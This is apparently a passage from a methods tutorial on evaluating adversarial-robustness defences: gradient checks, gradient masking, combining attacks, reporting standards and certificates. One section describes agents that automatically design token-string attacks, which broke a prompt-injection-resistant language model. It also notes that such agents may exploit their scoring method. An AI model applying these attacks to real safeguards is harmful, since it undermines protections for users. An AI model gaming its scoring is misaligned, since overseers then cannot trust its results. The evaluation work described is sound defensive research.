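A high measured accuracy may only reflect a mistake in the attack, so the tester should check the attack, starting with the gradient, before interpreting the result. Gradient checks take little time, and more computation cannot make up for skipping them. On the equilibrium model whose solver never converged, accuracy was still 80% after 1,000 attack steps, because every step followed a wrong gradient.

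### Is the gradient correct?

The first thing to measure is the inner solver's *residual*, the amount by which its final state misses the condition it should satisfy. For a network that looks for a fixed point $z=f(z,x)$, Yang and colleagues used the relative change from one more application of the layer:

$$r=\frac{\lVert f(z,x)-z\rVert}{\lVert f(z,x)\rVert}.$$

For a defence that minimises an objective, the residual is the size of that objective's gradient at the final state. Implicit differentiation also requires solving a linear system for the adjoint, and that system has its own residual.

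A solver can have a small residual and still be far from the solution. If each solver step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $q<1$, the remaining distance is at most the length of the next step divided by $1-q$. In the small game with the response $b=a$, $q$ is 0.4. At $a=1$ the solver's third state is 0.936 and its next step has length 0.0384, so the solution is $0.0384/0.6=0.064$ away. With $q=0.99$, a step of the same length could leave the solver 3.84 away from the solution. A practical test is to run the solver ten times as long on a few attacked inputs and see whether the gradient changes.

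A large residual is not a fault if the defence deliberately stops early, but the tester should then unroll the defence's steps instead of using implicit differentiation.

Next, the tester compares the gradient $g$ from the attack code with *finite differences*, which need only the loss. For a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a small number $h$,

$$\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}\approx g\cdot u,$$

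where $L$ is the attacker's loss after the whole defence has run. In the same game with two solver steps, moving $a$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the leader's payoff by −0.1682, a slope of −8.41. Unrolling gives the same number. Implicit differentiation gives −8.68 and the direct term alone −7, so both fail the test.

Both runs of the defence must use the same random numbers. If fresh noise typically changes the loss by 0.1, it adds an error of about 50 to the slope at $h=0.001$. Rounding errors also matter because the slope is small: a gradient of length 1 has a typical slope of only 0.018 along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions. If rounding changes each loss by up to $10^{-7}$, the slope can be off by 0.0001 at $h=10^{-3}$ and by 0.1 at $h=10^{-6}$. Higher-precision arithmetic reduces this error. Testing along $g$ itself gives a larger slope but cannot detect a missing part of the gradient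 at right angles to $g$, so the tester still needs random directions.

BPDA and surrogate gradients are approximations, so they will not pass exactly. The tester can instead compute both slopes in a few dozen directions and use their correlation to estimate the cosine of the angle between the approximate gradient and the true one.

A correct gradient can still be useless, as the metasmoothness results showed for training runs. The tester should repeat the comparison with $h$ about as large as an attack step. If the slope changes sign between the two scales, the code is right but the gradient is a poor guide for the attack. If a defence selects training examples or rounds its inputs, the gradient and the small-scale slope may both be zero even though larger changes have an effect.

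### Increasing the effort

Once the gradient passes its checks, the tester keeps increasing the number of solver steps in the gradient calculation, the number of attack steps and the number of random samples per step until the model's accuracy stops falling. The defence stays unchanged. Doubling one quantity at a time shows which one limits the attack. Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure was still getting stronger when memory limited their surrogate to 20 denoising steps.

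In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They also recommend random starting points and report that using at least ten has worked well.

The tester then raises the perturbation budget far beyond the one in the robustness claim. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is not working properly. The tester also measures accuracy at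 several budgets, and it should never rise as the budget grows.

Poisoning allows a similar check. If the attacker may add two copies of every training example, both with the same wrong label, almost any learner should fail.

### Signs of gradient masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack finds more failures than the gradient attack, the gradient attack has therefore missed something. Athalye and colleagues included this comparison in their 2018 list of five signs of gradient masking:

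1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. An attack without a perturbation limit fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

In each case, an attack does no better than a weaker or more restricted one, or fails where success should be easy. Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every kind of masking.

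For the transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest using the same model without its defence as the source, and choosing images that this model misclassifies with high confidence. They also suggest trying a strong adversarially trained model, or several models at once. SODEF failed this check because images transferred from its static model lowered its accuracy more than the attacks in its original evaluation had.

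The tester should run one gradient-free attack that uses the model's scores and another that uses only its final answer, because a defence can distort the scores without changing any decisions. For random search, Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. The unconverged equilibrium model failed the gradient-free check, since Square Attack succeeded on far more images than any gradient attack. A weak result from a gradient-free attack is little evidence that a random defence is robust, because such attacks generally do badly against random defences.

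The evaluation should compare the attacks image by image, since the gradient attack can have the better average and still miss images that the simpler attack breaks. If it misses many of these images and the gradient passed the finite-difference check, the likely causes are an unsuitable loss, a bad step size or a gradient that is misleading over longer distances.

Two further tests help locate a fault. If the defence uses randomness, the tester can fix the random numbers, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually. The tester can also run the attack on the undefended model or on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, the problem is in the attack.

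### How the guidance has changed

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes of the masking they found. A defence may contain steps with no useful derivative, make random choices, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. BPDA and EOT deal with the first two. For the third they proposed *reparameterisation*, which is relevant to defences that clean an image $x$ with an optimisation loop $g$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ instead of $x$, which avoids differentiating through the loop. The method works only if the attacker can find such a function and still reach damaging images within the budget.

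The 2019 guidelines contain a long checklist based on this experience. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in a published evaluation, but they call the list neither necessary nor sufficient and warn against following it mechanically. Some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy every item. The checklist doesn't include a solver residual or a finite-difference test, probably because few defences then solved a new problem for every input.

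A year later, Tramèr and colleagues documented their reasoning and failed attempts along with their final attacks. Earlier papers on broken defences had usually described only the attack that worked, which gave readers little help in attacking a new defence. All thirteen of their attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence where possible, finding the one or two components that matter, and adding complexity only when a simple attack fails. They also recommend a *consistent* loss, one whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent in the three-class example from Robey and colleagues.

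*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper, describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the checklist, citing its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks, and runs it at several budgets on 1,024 images. But the checklist requires an adaptive attack, and standard AutoAttack is not adaptive. In 2022, Croce and colleagues extended the guidance to defences that compute at test time.

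### Automating the adaptive attack

Software agents can now do some of the adapting, which is the largest change since then. In the AutoAdvExBench tests by Carlini and colleagues, an agent broke 13% of the published defences but 75% of 24 defences that teachers of a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. Giving the agent a paper on how to break the defence did not help significantly. An ensemble of agents later broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the rewritten ones.

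*Claudini* instead automates the design of general attack algorithms for language models, using agents that write, test and revise them in a loop. The algorithms search for a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output. The best one succeeded on all 50 held-out prompt-injection tasks against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed the algorithm on other models and with random target outputs.

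Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known attacks. On one model, the main agent reached a loss of 0.12 when it could read a library of 33 earlier methods, but got down only to 2.12 when it started with a single basic method and internet access. An agent testing a new kind of defence may therefore need good examples to work from.

*Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. This is reasonable when success is easy to verify, because an agent can try many more variations than a person would. The tester still has to define the threat model, and should rescore the finished attack with separate code that enforces the budget. *Claudini*'s procedure allows a person to intervene if an agent starts exploiting the scoring method.

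### Combining attacks example by example

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 400 of them and attack B breaks 350. They have 230 in common, so together they break 520. The remaining accuracy is 48%, because an attacker who knows the model can choose whichever attack works on each image. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%, and averaging the two would give 62.5%. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the combined figure is

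$$R_{\mathcal A}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{A\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\big].$$

Robust accuracy also depends on how many images are counted. If the test set includes another 100 images that the model gets wrong without an attack, the model's robust accuracy is 480 out of 1,100, or about 44%.

Combining attacks often adds little when one of them is much stronger. In one of Croce and colleagues' tests of HD, one transfer attack reduced accuracy to 54.1%, a second reduced it to 45.8%, and the two together reduced it to 45.2%.

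When the defence is random, combining attacks can overstate their success, because every extra attack gives the model another chance to make an error. If the model independently makes chance errors on 5% of images under each of four attacks, the combination appears to break 18.5%. Scoring the chosen images with new random draws avoids this overcount.

When a defence adapts to a whole batch, a tester who combines images from different attacked batches has to run the defence again on the combined batch, because the model would adapt differently to the new mixture. In data poisoning, the attacker has to commit to one poisoned training set. If one set causes errors on some test images and a second set causes errors on others, there may be no single trained model that makes both groups of errors. For an indiscriminate attack, the tester should therefore report the lowest accuracy under any one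 poisoned set.

### Comparing two attacks fairly

To find out whether a hypergradient helps, the tester should change only the gradient and keep the threat model, loss, starting points and random samples the same. Lee and Kim's comparison of the path adjoint with exact backpropagation on a ten-step purifier came close to this. Many other comparisons changed the loss or the search as well.

Attacks should be compared at equal compute, not at equal numbers of steps. If a gradient through the defence takes four times as long as a BPDA gradient, 100 steps with the first should be compared with 400 steps with the second. Plotting accuracy against compute is better still, since the attack that needs less compute per step may be stronger at first and weaker later. For a claim about the worst case, the important comparison is the one made after both attacks have stopped improving.

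Both attacks also need the same amount of tuning, on images not used in the final comparison. *Claudini* gave every attack the same number of arithmetic operations and the same length of token string, and scored the attacks on held-out targets. It also ran 100 tuning trials for each of the 25 best existing methods. The comparison was still unequal in one way, because the existing methods were tuned on one model while the agent worked through three.

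The spread between repeated runs shows whether a difference between attacks is larger than chance would produce. Lee and Kim used five runs and gave the standard deviation. When both attacks run on the same images, the images that only one attack breaks are the most informative. In the example above, A alone breaks 170 images and B alone breaks 120. If the attacks were equally good, a split of 290 images at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. To compare attacks, the tester should average over seeds. The robustness figure should instead be based on the best result across seeds, because an attacker who can try several will keep the best one.

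### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Perturbation budget, attacker's knowledge, order of moves, number of tries |
| Reference points | Accuracy without an attack; accuracy of the undefended model under attack |
| Gradient | Method, solver steps, residuals on attacked inputs, finite-difference error |
| Attack settings | Loss, step size, attack steps, restarts, random samples; accuracy after doubling each of the last three |
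| Simple attacks | Transfer and gradient-free results; number of inputs that only these attacks broke |
| Main result | Worst case per example, number of examples, rule for counting random errors |
| Repeats and compute | Number of seeds, spread of results, total compute including tuning |
| Materials | Code, trained weights and attacked inputs |

The last row matters because rebuilding a defence can take longer than attacking it. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but managed to run the defences from only 46. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to reimplement the defences as to evaluate them.

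### What certificates add

Even an exact gradient describes the attack's objective only near one input, so an attack that follows it can stop at a local maximum and miss a damaging input elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change alters a given prediction. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. If 300 of the 1,000 images have certificates for the correct answer and attacks break 520, robust accuracy is between 30% and 48%. Only the remaining 180 images are worth attacking further. If an attack breaks a certified image, the attack code or the certificate contains an error.

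For altered inputs, a widely used method is *randomised smoothing*. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the classifier's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$\rho=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $\rho$ is about 0.58. A perturbation of 8/255 on each of 3,072 colour values can have a length of 1.74, so this certificate covers a budget of only about 2.7/255 per value. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one. Since the software estimates $p$ from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance.

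For poisoned training data, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a range for every weight that contains all the values the attacker could cause. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient over all permitted changes to the data and widens the range accordingly. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient lies between −1 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the step, the weight lies between $0.9-0.2=0.7$ and $1.1+0.1=1.2$. A prediction has a certificate if it stays the same for every combination of weights within the final ranges.

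These ranges can be far too wide, because the method assumes the worst poison for each weight separately, but the attacker must choose one poisoned data set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured the gap on a problem with 128 training examples, ten model weights and an attacker who may flip one label. The widths of the ten exact ranges added up to 15.3. The problem was small enough to try every flip, and for each weight some flip reached each end of its exact range. The fast method gave a total width of 339.7, about 22 times as much. It took 2.2 seconds, while computing the exact ranges took 54 minutes.

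The gap makes the fast certificates weak on some larger problems, particularly those with several classes. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues first had to reduce each image to 32 features, and even then Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every test. But it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.
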